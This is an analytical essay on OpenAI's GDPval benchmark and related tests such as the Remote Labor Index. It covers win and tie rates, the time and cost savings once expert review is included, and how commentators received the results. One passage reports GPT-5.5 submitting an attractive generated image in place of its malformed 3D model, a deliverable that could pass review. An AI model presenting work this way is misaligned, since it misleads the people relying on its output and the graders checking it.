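A more doubtful assumption is that the reviewer can always tell a good draft from a bad one. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, even though they could compare the model's work with a human expert's finished deliverable. Someone checking a model's legal memo at work has no other lawyer's memo to compare it with. The 109 minutes is also only a rough substitute for real review time. Graders had to read at least two deliverables and write a justification, which takes longer than reading one, but they didn't have to verify every figure before sending the work to a client.

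Lijo objects more broadly that measuring time doesn't distinguish careful checking from careless checking. An expert who only skims a draft looks very productive, but whoever finds the mistakes later has to deal with them. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when told the true error rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment didn't measure human reviewers, but people are also tempted to check less when they expect few errors.

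Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the cost of errors a reviewer misses, which matters most when those errors are expensive. Trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task, but nearly 2% of its deliverables were dangerous or harmful. If a reviewer missed one in ten of those, about one task in 550 would result in dangerous or harmful work being accepted, while the savings on all 550 would come to around $30,000. A wrong diagnosis or a badly drafted contract could easily cost that much, though a mistake in a shop's stock list isn't likely to. Human experts make such mistakes too, but nobody measured how often.

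The formula also overstates the time saved in two ways. It leaves out the time needed to write GDPval's detailed requests, and it combines the average win rate with the average task time, even though the models did worse on longer tasks. Suppose that half the tasks take 2 hours and GPT-5 succeeds on 50% of them, while the other half take about 11.5 hours and it succeeds on 28%. The averages match those in the paper, but the ratio for one try is 1.03 instead of 1.12, because most of the successes are on the short tasks, where they save little time. An expert who learned which tasks suit the model could recover some of the difference by doing the others alone.

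The paper is inconsistent about whether *w* includes ties, but this matters less for GPT-5. Using the clear-win rate of 35.5% instead of the win-or-tie rate of 39.0% would give time ratios of 1.08 and 1.26. The win-or-tie rate is the more sensible input because a tied draft doesn't need redoing.

The value of a losing draft is probably the largest of these effects, so 1.12 is likely too low for routine work, where a few flaws do no harm. But even 1.12 may be too high for work where one missed error can be very expensive.

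### GPT-5.2: better work, done more slowly

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking produced its GDPval deliverables more than 11 times as fast as experts and at less than 1% of the cost. These are again naive ratios. OpenAI suggested that the model could help with professional work "when paired with human oversight", but did not estimate how much time or money would be saved once that oversight was included. It described the figures as "based on historical metrics" without saying which ones.

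If the human baseline is still 404 minutes and $361 per task, GPT-5.2 took up to 37 minutes and cost up to $3.61. GPT-5 took 4.5 minutes and cost 76 cents. GPT-5.2 therefore took perhaps eight times as long as GPT-5, but its win-or-tie rate was 70.9%, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5.

The most likely reason is that GPT-5.2 did more work on each task. OpenAI ran it on GDPval at "heavy" reasoning effort, the highest setting in its ChatGPT Pro subscription, and notes that the model has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacks. Models need more time when they reason longer and when they create, inspect and correct files. Among earlier models, the speed ratio also fell as win rates rose, from 327 for GPT-4o to 161 for o3 and 90 for GPT-5. OpenAI also charged 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1.

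Trading speed for quality makes sense when the expert's time is the main expense. The following rough estimates, which are not OpenAI's, use the September formulas with the December win rates. The human and review times are unchanged, and GPT-5.2 is assumed to be as slow and expensive as OpenAI's statement allows.

| Model and choice of *w* | *w* | Time: try once | Time: keep trying | Cost: try once | Cost: keep trying |
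|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, clear wins | 35.5% | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5, wins or ties | 38.8% | 1.12 | 1.38 | 1.17 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, clear wins | 49.8% | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, wins or ties | 70.9% | 1.53 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.86 |

If ties count as successes, trying the model once saves about 11% of the time with GPT-5 and 35% with GPT-5.2. That gain is large, but much smaller than the jump in win rate might suggest. If only clear wins count, GPT-5.2 saves just 14%. Counting ties made little difference for GPT-5, but it makes a big difference for GPT-5.2 because that model tied so often.

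GPT-5.2's slowness also raises the break-even win rate for time to 36% and lowers the maximum speedup, for a perfect model, to about 2.8 times. But the formula counts the model's running time as the expert's working time. That hardly mattered when the model took 4.5 minutes, but GPT-5.2 takes 37. An expert who does something else while it runs would reach a speedup of 1.78 times with one try and 2.63 times with repeated tries.

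The estimates also assume that reviewing a GPT-5.2 draft takes as long as reviewing one from September. Better drafts might need less checking, but probably not much less. In Lijo's mathematical model of a careful reviewer, halving the error rate cuts checking time by a fixed number of minutes, however low the error rate is. The time saved therefore grows much more slowly than the AI improves, until errors are so rare that checking isn't worthwhile.

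Mollick did a similar calculation in *Management as AI superpower*, on One Useful Thing. For a seven-hour task with an hour of checking and a 72% chance of success, he gets an average saving of three hours. The formula gives about four hours for the same inputs, before subtracting time for writing the request and waiting, so he may have allowed an hour for those. With OpenAI's longer review time and the 37-minute wait, the saving is about 2 hours 35 minutes.

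### Timing experts with and without AI

All these estimates depend on a model of how people work. An alternative is to give the tasks to experts, let some of them use AI and record how long they take. *Joules-to-GDP*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Stanford and two other universities, includes such data from the company Snorkel AI.

This data set adds two human deliverables for each of the 220 public tasks. One expert worked without AI, and the recorded time covers reading the request and files, doing the work and checking it. A different expert used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's ordinary web chat. Both models are newer than any in OpenAI's first round. The second expert's time includes writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. This expert could fix a flawed draft, whereas OpenAI's formula assumes the expert starts again.

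The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, with tasks weighted by their sector's share of GDP and by employment. That makes them 1.3 times as fast, which is within the range that Patwardhan and colleagues calculated for GPT-5 and below the estimates for GPT-5.2 on wins and ties. The 95% interval runs from 5.3% more time to 45.9% less, so the data are compatible with no saving.

Even the 23% may not describe all 220 tasks. The table that gives the interval appears to count only tasks on which GLM 5.2, working alone, matched the expert who had used AI. On tasks where it matched the expert who had worked without AI, other figures in the paper imply that AI users saved about 42%. The saving depends heavily on which tasks are counted, and the average over all 220 could differ from both figures.

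Different people did the two versions, so some of the difference on any one task comes from the people. A fast worker without AI can easily finish sooner than a slow one with it, and on some tasks the expert with AI did take longer. If the same person did both versions, the second attempt would benefit from the first. The usual solution is to assign many people to each version at random, which would be expensive for tasks this long.

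Experts with AI worked faster, and their work was apparently better too, since GLM 5.2 matched it only about half as often as it matched the work of experts without AI. OpenAI's formulas can't capture this improvement because they treat the quality of the expert's work as fixed. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged these comparisons. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 sampled comparisons, about as often as GDPval's human graders agreed with each other.

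*Joules-to-GDP* also reports that GLM 5.2, working on its own, took 22.7 minutes and cost $1.92 per task on average. On tasks where it matched the expert working without AI, it was roughly nine times as fast as the expert, close to the naive ratio of 11 that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.2. On tasks where it matched the expert working with AI, it took 84% less time than that expert.

GLM 5.2 earned $74.19 per task at a cost of $1.92, not counting expert review. At OpenAI's figure of $86 per review, checking every deliverable would cost more than the work earned. The comparison is loose, because the two amounts come from different experts and different weightings, and quicker tasks may need less checking, but it shows that the return depends heavily on whether someone has to review the work.

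A model that succeeded reliably would need less review. GLM 5.2 was fairly reliable against the experts without AI. The tasks it won or tied in all four attempts were worth $57.12 on average across the whole set. Against the experts with AI, that figure was $3.48, less than half the $7.92 cost of the four attempts.

The release also includes GDPWorks, a set of 83 additional tasks from Snorkel AI, with both kinds of expert deliverable and the time each took. It covers 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. The tasks are longer, with a median of 4 hours without AI, and typically come with six reference files, compared with one for GDPval tasks. The paper's results don't include GDPWorks, so it is still unknown whether AI saves more or less time on this harder work.

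Experiments on other professional tasks have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), consultants, data analysts and managers worked faster with AI, and their average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale. Grades improved less on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, and that improvement could have been due to chance. But in a study by the research group METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Lijo, who reanalysed the data, notes that these developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

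That is a reason to be cautious about savings that users report themselves. OpenAI said in December that the average user of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large companies, reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day, a range that includes the 11% the try-once formula gives for GPT-5, though the agreement may well be a coincidence.

Simulations suggest that AI models could speed up more work than they are currently used for. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan and Hatgis-Kessell (2026) estimate that today's models could substantially speed up at least half of a worker's tasks in 47% of US occupations. They found little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Beyond the basic limits of a chatbot, they name privacy and companies' own software systems as the main obstacles. GDPval excludes tasks that involve either,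 so its time savings apply to work without those obstacles.

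## How the first results were received, September to November 2025

Early commentators mostly accepted GDPval's win rates and argued about what they meant for jobs. OpenAI expected models to take over routine tasks and leave people with better work, while some outside observers expected much larger changes to the economy. At the end of October, another group of researchers published the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on whole freelance projects. GPT-5 had matched or beaten the expert in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons, but it completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

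### What the scores meant for jobs

Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told TechCrunch that people in the tested occupations could now use models to "offload some of their work and do potentially higher value things", according to the launch report that BusinessGhana reposted. OpenAI also argued in its announcement that models could handle routine tasks and people would spend more time on work that needs creativity and judgment.

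GDPval can't show whether this will happen. An employer might give someone who finishes a report early more interesting work, or just another report. The time savings were also small in autumn 2025. OpenAI itself estimated that GPT-5 made an expert only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, including the time spent checking drafts.

Tejal Patwardhan, who leads OpenAI's evaluations, told TechCrunch that the pace of progress encouraged her. The pace matters because OpenAI wanted the test to show what models can do before the effects appear in the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that economists usually track AI through adoption, usage and GDP growth, and that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. But the test doesn't show how soon, or whether, businesses will use the models.

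TechCrunch's reporter was more guarded, objecting that GDPval tests only the writing of reports, while most jobs involve much more. The test also includes spreadsheets, videos and engineering drawings, but most jobs involve more than producing any of these. The reporter concluded that OpenAI might need a more comprehensive test before it could say definitively that its models outperform people.

Ethan Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that AIs had "quietly crossed a threshold" and could now do "real, economically relevant work". The results support this fairly modest claim. A model can do useful work without matching an expert, and only about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use.

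Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI's GDPval LLM benchmark* recommends GDPval as a way to compare the costs of digital and human labour. It favours models that get a task right the first time, because back-and-forth drives up computing costs, and it calls failure rates critical. The advice is sound, but reviewing extra drafts costs more than computing them. By OpenAI's figures, each extra draft from GPT-5 cost 76 cents to produce and $86 to review.

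### A competitor in first place

OpenAI published a ranking in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 by almost nine points. TechRadar put Claude's win in its headline. OpenAI attributed the win more to the appearance of Claude's deliverables than to their content. The Decoder pointed to the mix of file types, since over 80% of the deliverables were in formats that suited Claude.

Another company's model came first, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't design the test to favor its own models. But the two findings that helped OpenAI most didn't depend on the ranking: AI was approaching expert quality, and OpenAI's models were improving quickly.

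Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the scores in the newsletter Import AI but did not dwell on Claude's lead. He was much more interested in the test's existence.

### The case for GDPval

Clark called GDPval "extremely well put together" and suggested that it could become for the wider economy what SWE-Bench, a widely used test of fixing software bugs, is for coding. Clark cited the experience of the professionals, the range of occupations, and the reference files and varied formats, which capture some of the messiness of real work. Clark argued that models were already close to matching people in 44 occupations and would soon be better than many people at these tasks, a situation Clark called "not normal".

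Clark infers rather quickly that a model that does well on an occupation's tasks can fill its niche. A concierge, for example, has to talk to guests as well as write good procedures. Clark also presented "100x faster and 100x cheaper" as the more significant finding, without OpenAI's caveat that the figures leave out human oversight. But Clark was more careful about the economy as a whole in the same issue of the newsletter, writing that AI's effects depend on two unknowns. One is how capable models become. GDPval provides evidence about this. The other is how fast they spread, especially into regulated industries and physical work.

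The range of occupations is probably the best argument for GDPval. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, describes a comparison of several benchmarks in which GDPval had the best coverage, with 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. All the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the activities, so GDPval alone covered most of the activities that any of them did. OpenAI's claim that GDPval covers "the majority" of work activities is compatible with the 47.8% figure because it refers only to activities within the 44 chosen occupations.

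### Objections and OpenAI's answers

A common objection was that whoever specifies the task has already done part of the work. The public tasks support this. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim. In both cases, someone has already decided what document is needed and collected most of the material.

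Brand and Burnham call GDPval's realism "doubly limited" because its tasks are self-contained and the model has no messy working environment to search through. They contrast it with APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor in which models do banking, consulting and legal tasks among duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects. The best score as of February 2026 was 30%, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. The messy files may not be the main reason for the low scores, since Mercor also refined its tasks to make them harder for models.

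OpenAI conceded the point from the start. Its researchers had shown that GPT-5 did worse with shorter, vaguer requests, and they promised later versions of GDPval with more ambiguity. They responded similarly to the objection that a model gets one attempt, with no colleagues or clients to consult. The announcement says that GDPval doesn't cover, for example, revising a legal brief after a client's comments or reworking an analysis after spotting an anomaly.

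OpenAI had a stronger defence against criticism about formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues list subjective grading among the test's advantages, and clients do pay for slides that look good. But if a grader misses a wrong figure, the vote stands, even though a client who found the error later would change their mind about the slides. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how OpenAI encouraged graders to judge as a paying customer would, rather than on superficial qualities.

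The name also drew criticism, since "GDPval" suggests that a score measures a share of GDP. OpenAI says it used GDP only as a starting point for choosing industries and occupations. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP, and the test covers only part of their work. A score of 47.6% therefore doesn't mean that a model can produce 47.6% of GDP or of any part of it. Brand and Burnham conclude that GDPval does not live up to its name, though they still expect models that improve on it to become more useful in practice.

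They also found that some tasks get easier as time passes. More than half of all the tasks involve research, usually on the live web, and about 5%, or 11 of the 220 public tasks, are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write once the half-year is over. This could raise a later model's score by a few points at most.

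### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete freelance projects from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed the test with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Scale AI said that freelance work shows most clearly what agents can do on their own, because each project comes with a brief, a price and a finished product.

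The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way and, after filtering these and adding some from other sources, had 240. The original work had taken over 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. One project asks for a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features, and another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

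The agent receives the brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass by majority vote, and it corresponds to GDPval's win-or-tie rate.

| | GDPval, public tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 220 | 240 |
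| Source | Experts adapted tasks from their careers | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Average grading time | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Agreement between graders | 71% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5's score | 38.8% | 1.7% |

Manus, a commercial product that can use several AI models, scored highest of the six agents, with 2.5%. That works out at six projects, compared with five each for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four for GPT-5, so the gaps are too small for the ranking to mean much. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value.

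The high agreement between evaluators is less impressive than it looks, because evaluators who fail nearly every project will agree on most of them by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves.

Still, many of the failures were so obvious that they left little room for disagreement. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. The failures included a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes and, in other projects, a house that changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next.

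### How both results can be true

Mazeika and colleagues explain the difference by saying that GDPval shows how well AI can assist people, while their own test measures whether AI can replace people on a whole project. They describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar designs. Both give the model a complete brief and the necessary files, allow one submission, and have people compare the product with a human's. Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, yet agents failed almost all of its projects. So GDPval's detailed requests and lack of interaction can't explain much of the gap between the two results.

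The kind of work explains more. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end software, which tilts it towards design, video and other multimedia. Models were weak at such work in 2025, and GDPval shows signs of this too, with Claude Opus 4.1 scoring 17% for film and video editors. The few successes in the Remote Labor Index included short audio jobs, logos and advertisements, as well as report writing and code for interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

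*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, found that success rates did not fall as human completion time rose. Project length may therefore not be the explanation, even though these projects take people an average of 29 hours. Agents finished some long jobs in minutes and failed at shorter ones, such as transcribing music. Length may matter more on GDPval, where models did worse on longer tasks.

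Brand and Burnham report that the agents at first also had only one hour per project and little relevant software. Programs such as Photoshop did not run on the Linux system that some agents used. The researchers then added software and allowed more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still reached only about 4%.

The human standard may also have been higher than GDPval's. Freelancers chose which past projects to sell to the researchers and probably avoided their worst ones. Some of GDPval's deliverables were also existing work, but experts made others for the test, with no paying client to satisfy.

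### The Remote Labor Index in 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best automation rate on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard to 15.8%, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Import AI (2026) gives the figure first published for Fable 5, 16.1%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is nearly five points, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

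The rise from 2.5% reflects better models and a much more generous set-up. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. The budget rose from $30 to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. This improved results, which suggests that GDPval's single attempt may understate what models can do with feedback.

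Attractive work could mislead graders here too. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its 3D model, which was malformed. A grader would have to open the model to notice. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%, even though the researchers had calibrated the judge on earlier models. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order.

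### The ICLR version of the paper

Patwardhan and colleagues revised the GDPval paper for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Midway through the discussion period, someone exploited a security flaw and released the identities of authors and reviewers for many submissions, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR (2026) froze the discussion and reset all review scores to their values before authors replied.

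Besides changing how they described the overall results and GPT-5's strengths, the researchers narrowed their claims about the test's scope. In the abstract of the October version, Patwardhan and colleagues described GDPval as measuring "real-world economically valuable tasks". This became "digital knowledge-work tasks" in the revised abstract and "knowledge-work tasks" in the conference proceedings abstract. The new wording partly answers the complaint that the researchers claim the test covers too much of the economy, but the title still refers to economically valuable tasks in general. The researchers also corrected the source of their work activities from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to O\*NET. Comparing the versions does not reveal which changes the reviewers asked for.

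In an ethics statement in the conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that people could misuse the results to make "premature claims about job replacement" or to single out occupations for automation without context. They say they tried to reduce this risk by stressing the test's limitations, including the difference between what models can do and what businesses adopt. They add that the findings should not inform decisions about hiring, firing, promotion or pay. Employers may disagree, since the paper also compares the cost of GPT-5's work with the wages of the people who normally do it.

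## December 2025: GPT-5.2 and the passing of parity

On 11 December 2025, eleven weeks after the first GDPval results, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Graders rated GPT-5.2 Thinking's work at least as good as the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 Pro, a slower version that costs twelve times as much per token, reached 74.1%.

Both versions beat the experts much more often than they lost, so they had passed parity. But the rise from 38.8% to 70.9% exaggerates the improvement over GPT-5, because graders declared far more ties in December.

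OpenAI left other companies' models out of its announcement. Fortune's report on the launch, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 53.3% wins or ties and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 59.6%.

### Which model passed 50% first

OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking "our first model that performs at or above a human expert level", a claim only about its own models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* left out that limit, reporting that OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 Thinking as the first model to reach that level. The article's table of benchmark results has no GDPval score for Gemini 3 Pro.

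Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which both scored above 50%, were on sale before GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* dates Google's model to 18 November and Anthropic's to 24 November. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, also says Gemini 3 was released the week before Claude. Of the models whose scores OpenAI and Fortune reported, Gemini 3 Pro was therefore the first to pass 50%, about three weeks before GPT-5.2.

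Gemini 3 Pro's 53.3% and Claude's 59.6% count ties as well as wins, so a model reaches parity, winning as often as it loses, at 50% plus half its tie share. Gemini 3 Pro had therefore passed parity only if fewer than 6.6% of its comparisons were ties, and Claude only if fewer than 19.2% were. Fortune gives neither model's tie share. If they tied as rarely as GPT-5, both had passed parity. If they tied as often as GPT-5.2 Pro, only Claude had, and if they tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking, neither had.

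Gemini's lead over the 50% line is also smaller than the margin of error, about 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 has the better claim to be the first model that matched the experts, and GPT-5.2 is the first whose published results are detailed enough to show that it did.

### Wins, ties and losses

An appendix to the announcement lists the results as wins or ties, clear wins, and a count labelled "no ties". The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

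| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Wins per loss | 0.58 | 1.71 | 2.32 |

GPT-5.2 Pro is above 50% on all three of OpenAI's counts. GPT-5.2 Thinking has a clear-win rate of 49.8%, the figure that Epoch AI shows by default. Although this is just below 50%, it is ten points above the 39.5% that two equals would each win if they tied 21.1% of the time, as Thinking and the experts did.

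OpenAI does not state how many comparisons it ran in December. If it used the same design as in September, the margin of error is at most about seven points, and Thinking's 61.0% on the "no ties" count exceeds 50% by more than that margin.

OpenAI also doesn't define "no ties", and two possible definitions fail to reproduce its figures. The more obvious one, dropping the ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses, gives 63.1% for Thinking and 69.8% for Pro, which are both too high. Counting each tie as half a win gives 60.4% and 67.1%, which are closer, but the remaining differences are too large to be explained by rounding.

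A third possibility, which fits better, is that the "no ties" figures come from graders' rankings. OpenAI's September announcement, as quoted by Import AI, said graders first ranked the deliverables and then gave one of three verdicts, including a tie. If graders had to rank one deliverable first, the ranking would produce a result without ties. The figures would then mean that graders who called two deliverables equally good still ranked GPT-5.2's first slightly more than half the time (53% for Thinking and 54% for Pro). This is a plausible guess. If it is right, "no ties" is the best of the three counts for comparing models from different rounds, because a grader's willingness to call a tie wouldn't affect it.

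The size of the improvement depends heavily on how ties are counted. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32.1 points, the "no ties" rate by 23.9 and the clear-win rate by 14.3. Additional ties make up 17.8 points, or more than half, of the headline win-or-tie increase.

The headline win-or-tie rate also understates the difference between the two versions of GPT-5.2. Pro's rate was only 3.2 points higher than Thinking's, but Pro won outright 10.2 points more often and tied less often.

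### Why graders declared more ties

GPT-5.2 Thinking tied with the experts more than six times as often as GPT-5, although the table's "no ties" count puts the two models about equally far from an even split, with GPT-5 13 points below it and Thinking 11 points above. The simplest explanation for the additional ties is that GPT-5.2's work was closer in quality to the experts', so graders found it harder to choose, but these figures make that hard to accept as the main reason.

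A small extension of the S-curve makes the argument more exact. Let *d* again be the model's advantage over the expert, and suppose that a grader declares a tie whenever the difference they see is smaller than some threshold *c*. Then

chance of a win = 1/(1 + e^(*c* − *d*)), and chance of a loss = 1/(1 + e^(*c* + *d*)),

and the remaining comparisons are ties. GPT-5's results imply a *d* of −0.53 and a *c* of 0.07. With a threshold that low, ties could never exceed 3.5%, even for a model exactly as good as the experts. GPT-5.2 Thinking's results imply a *d* of 0.44 and a *c* of 0.45, so the threshold had grown more than sixfold.

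The threshold in this formula is measured relative to how much the results vary between comparisons, so it would also rise if the work became more consistent in quality. That probably happened to some extent. GPT-5 produced some good work and some files with missing sections or stray black squares, and a more reliable model should have more close contests. But a better model can't remove the variation that comes from graders, who often disagreed about the same deliverable, so it is hard to believe that the total variation shrank to a sixth of what it was.

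The reason could be that OpenAI changed the instructions, for example by telling graders not to force a choice between deliverables of similar quality, or that it hired different graders. A new grading option can't be the reason, because graders could already choose "as good as" in September. The 38.8% for GPT-5 is the September figure, so OpenAI apparently reused the old grades instead of regrading GPT-5 in December.

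Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the conference version of the GDPval paper explains the change. The most likely main cause is a difference in how graders worked, but the evidence for it is indirect.

If it is the cause, the formula can estimate what each model would have scored in the other round. GPT-5.2 Thinking would have won or tied about 62% of its comparisons with September's threshold, and GPT-5 about 48% with December's. That would have put GPT-5 close to OpenAI's parity line without any improvement in its work. With either threshold, GPT-5.2 Thinking scores about 23 points higher than GPT-5, close to the 23.9-point gain on the "no ties" count.

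The same problem affects Claude, whose win-or-tie rate rose by 12 points from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.1 tied as rarely as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking, about nine of those points would come from extra ties. Without the tie shares, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise came from ties.

### What else changed besides the model

A gain of 23 or 24 points is still large, and far more than noise could produce. It is less clear how much of it came from a better model, because OpenAI changed several other things at the same time.

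One of them was the software. GPT-5 had made its office documents with general-purpose code. GPT-5.2 came with new ChatGPT features for building spreadsheets and presentations, which OpenAI presumably used for the test, since its account of the GDPval result mentions them. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a long review by an AI commentator, also quotes parts of what appear to be ChatGPT's hidden instructions for GPT-5.2, published by a user. They include an instruction to read a separate guide to tools and workflow before making a PDF. This resembles the prompt OpenAI wrote for GPT-5 in September, which, together with some other changes to the set-up, added 5 points.

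GPT-5.2 also seems to have done more reasoning, since it apparently worked much longer on each task than GPT-5 had. In September, raising GPT-5 from its weakest reasoning setting to its strongest had improved its result by as much as 6.1 points. If the new tools and extra reasoning added as much as the earlier prompt and reasoning gains combined, they would account for about 11 of the 24 points. The tools might have added more than a prompt, and the extra reasoning might have added less than 6.1 points because GPT-5 was already at a high setting.

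Kahn reports that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president for training research, declined to answer questions about the exact methods behind GPT-5.2, but said the company had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. OpenAI said it had designed the model to be better at creating spreadsheets and building presentations, two of the most common deliverables in GDPval. In September, it had also found that further training could raise GPT-5's score on the test. OpenAI therefore probably trained GPT-5.2 on this kind of work, though nothing published shows that it used GDPval's own tasks.

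GPT-5.2's general training data is unlikely to have accidentally included the public copies of those tasks. According to Mowshowitz, the model's knowledge ends in August 2025, and OpenAI published the 220 tasks in late September. OpenAI could still have trained the model on its private tasks, or on the public ones at a later stage.

Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI had made the model better at a narrow range of common tasks rather than more intelligent. He cites OpenAI's own safety tests in biology, hacking and AI research, where GPT-5.2 did not seem more capable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from the month before. But GPT-5.2 Thinking also scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and training on slides and spreadsheets wouldn't explain that gain. Most likely, GPT-5.2 was a better model in general and OpenAI had also prepared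 it particularly well for office work.

Results on a similar test suggest a smaller improvement, though over a shorter time. On OpenAI's internal set of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers, the average score rose from 59.1% for GPT-5.1 to 68.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for GPT-5.1, which had come out only a month earlier. The announcement's table instead lists GPT-5's score in the GPT-5.1 column, marked with the older model's name. The Decoder described the GDPval rise as a jump of over 80% "in just a month", but GPT-5 came out in August, four months before GPT-5.2.

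Even measured over four months, this was faster than before. The linear trend through OpenAI's earlier models would have reached about 46% by December. Mowshowitz attributes part of the speed-up to the models being on the steep part of an S-curve, where "a little extra help gets you above human remarkably often". The formula supports this, since an improvement that takes a model from 37% to 61% would take one at GPT-4o's level from 12% to only 27%.

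The steepness of the curve explains only part of the latest gain. Measured by *d*, which corrects for this, OpenAI's models improved by about 0.10 a month from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and about 0.24 a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. If tools and extra reasoning account for half of the latest gain, the model itself improved only slightly faster than its predecessors.

Most of this doesn't matter to an employer, who pays for ChatGPT and gets the model, the tools and the long reasoning together. That package had become much better at producing documents. The distinction matters for forecasting, because a company can add a good set of document tools only once. OpenAI could separate the effects by running GPT-5 with the new tools and having the same graders judge both models, but it has not published such a test.

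### How commentators received the result

The press mostly treated GPT-5.2 as a move in OpenAI's competition with Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" after the release of Gemini 3 Pro and shifted staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that this had helped with the release but that the company had been building GPT-5.2 for many months.

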